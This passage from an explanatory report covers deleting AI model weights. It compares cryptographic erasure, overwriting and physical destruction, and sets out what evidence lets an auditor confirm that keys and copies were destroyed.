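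A cloud customer has even less control, since overwriting a file may create a new version on a different disk. Infosec Institute's *Cloud data sanitization best practices for secure storage* reports that Google Cloud began relying entirely on cryptographic erasure in November 2025 because modern storage had become too large and complex to overwrite.

Physical destruction is the most certain method, according to Chandramouli and colleagues, but it is expensive and creates waste. It also destroys everyone else's data on the disk, so a cloud customer can't ask for it when deleting one model. The draft's techniques include burning, melting and dissolving in acid. It recommends shredding and pulverising only for the least sensitive data, because they become less effective as data is packed more densely. Shooting a hole through a drive may leave the rest of its data readable in a laboratory.

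Infosec Institute says that Microsoft's Azure shreds or pulverises old disks. If the data was always encrypted, this is less worrying than the draft's advice suggests, because the fragments contain only ciphertext.

| | Cryptographic erasure | Overwriting | Physical destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the 1.4 PB of checkpoints, at 10 GB per second | Under a second, after any waiting period | About 39 hours | Depends on the number of disks |
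| Forgotten encrypted copies | Become unreadable | Remain | Remain |
| Forgotten plaintext copies | Remain | Remain | Remain |
| Available to a cloud customer | Yes, with control of the key | Rarely | No |

The great advantage of cryptographic erasure is that it works on encrypted copies the owner can't find, including a stolen copy if the thief has never had the key. But the ciphertext remains, so AES must stay secure for as long as the contents are sensitive. If a model could cause mass deaths, the owner should also delete the encrypted files.

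In the worked case with 40 customers, the team deleted the files before destroying the keys so that it could still correct mistakes. If someone is stealing a dangerous model, the owner should destroy the keys first, provided it is sure it wants the model gone.

### Evidence for an auditor

An auditor can confirm that a disk was overwritten by reading it and finding zeros. Cryptographic erasure leaves the encrypted files unchanged, so the auditor has to rely on evidence that the keys were destroyed.

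| Evidence | What it supports | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| KMS deletion record | The service destroyed a particular key at a particular time | Backups, exports and other wrapping keys |
| HSM log | The device erased its copy of the key | Copies in other devices, or the original of an imported key |
| Failed attempt to decrypt | The usual way to open the file no longer works | Other ways to open it |
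| Inventory of files and keys | The owner searched for copies and dealt with those it found | Copies that the search missed |
| Signed statement | A named person accepts responsibility | A mistake or a lie |

The auditor should also ask what a success message means. Chandramouli and Hibbard's draft distinguishes verification, which checks whether the operation finished properly, from validation, which decides whether it protected the data. In the draft's sample statement for a fictional hard drive, the drive may find a defect where it stores a key. If so, it tries to rewrite that location and reports success if everything else worked. An auditor who saw only the success message wouldn't know that part of the key might remain.

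The draft's sample certificate lists the maker, model and serial number of the storage device, the erasure technique and the people who checked the result. A cloud customer usually doesn't know which disks held its files. A more useful certificate for a model would list:

- the hash of each encrypted file;
- every wrapping key that protected its data key, and when the KMS destroyed each one;
- the dates when caches and KMS backups expired;
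- any errors, and any copies that the owner couldn't trace.

This fits the final text, which according to BitRaser calls for records of encryption settings, key handling and error handling.

Even a complete file of evidence doesn't prove that no copy survives. Copying a file leaves the original unchanged, and a log records the copying only if it covered that system at the time. Suppose 20 copies of a model exist and each has a 98% chance of being in the inventory, independently of the others. The chance that the inventory has missed at least one is about one in three. Chandramouli and Hibbard similarly point out that if an organisation loses track of some disks, its certificates show only that it sanitized the others.

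Specialists haven't settled what would count as proof. In January 2026, Chandramouli and colleagues, including both people who wrote NIST's guideline, listed this as an open question. At that time, IEEE's guidance on sanitizing cloud storage was still in development.

An owner can make the evidence of deletion much stronger by limiting copies while the model is in use. If it encrypted the weights from the first save, and the KMS released the data key only to 12 servers running approved code, the auditor can investigate those 12 servers instead of the whole company. The auditor still has to trust the hardware and the code. A provider in that position could honestly sign a statement that it had destroyed every key and copy it knew of, and describe how it had searched, but it shouldn't sign a statement that no copy exists.
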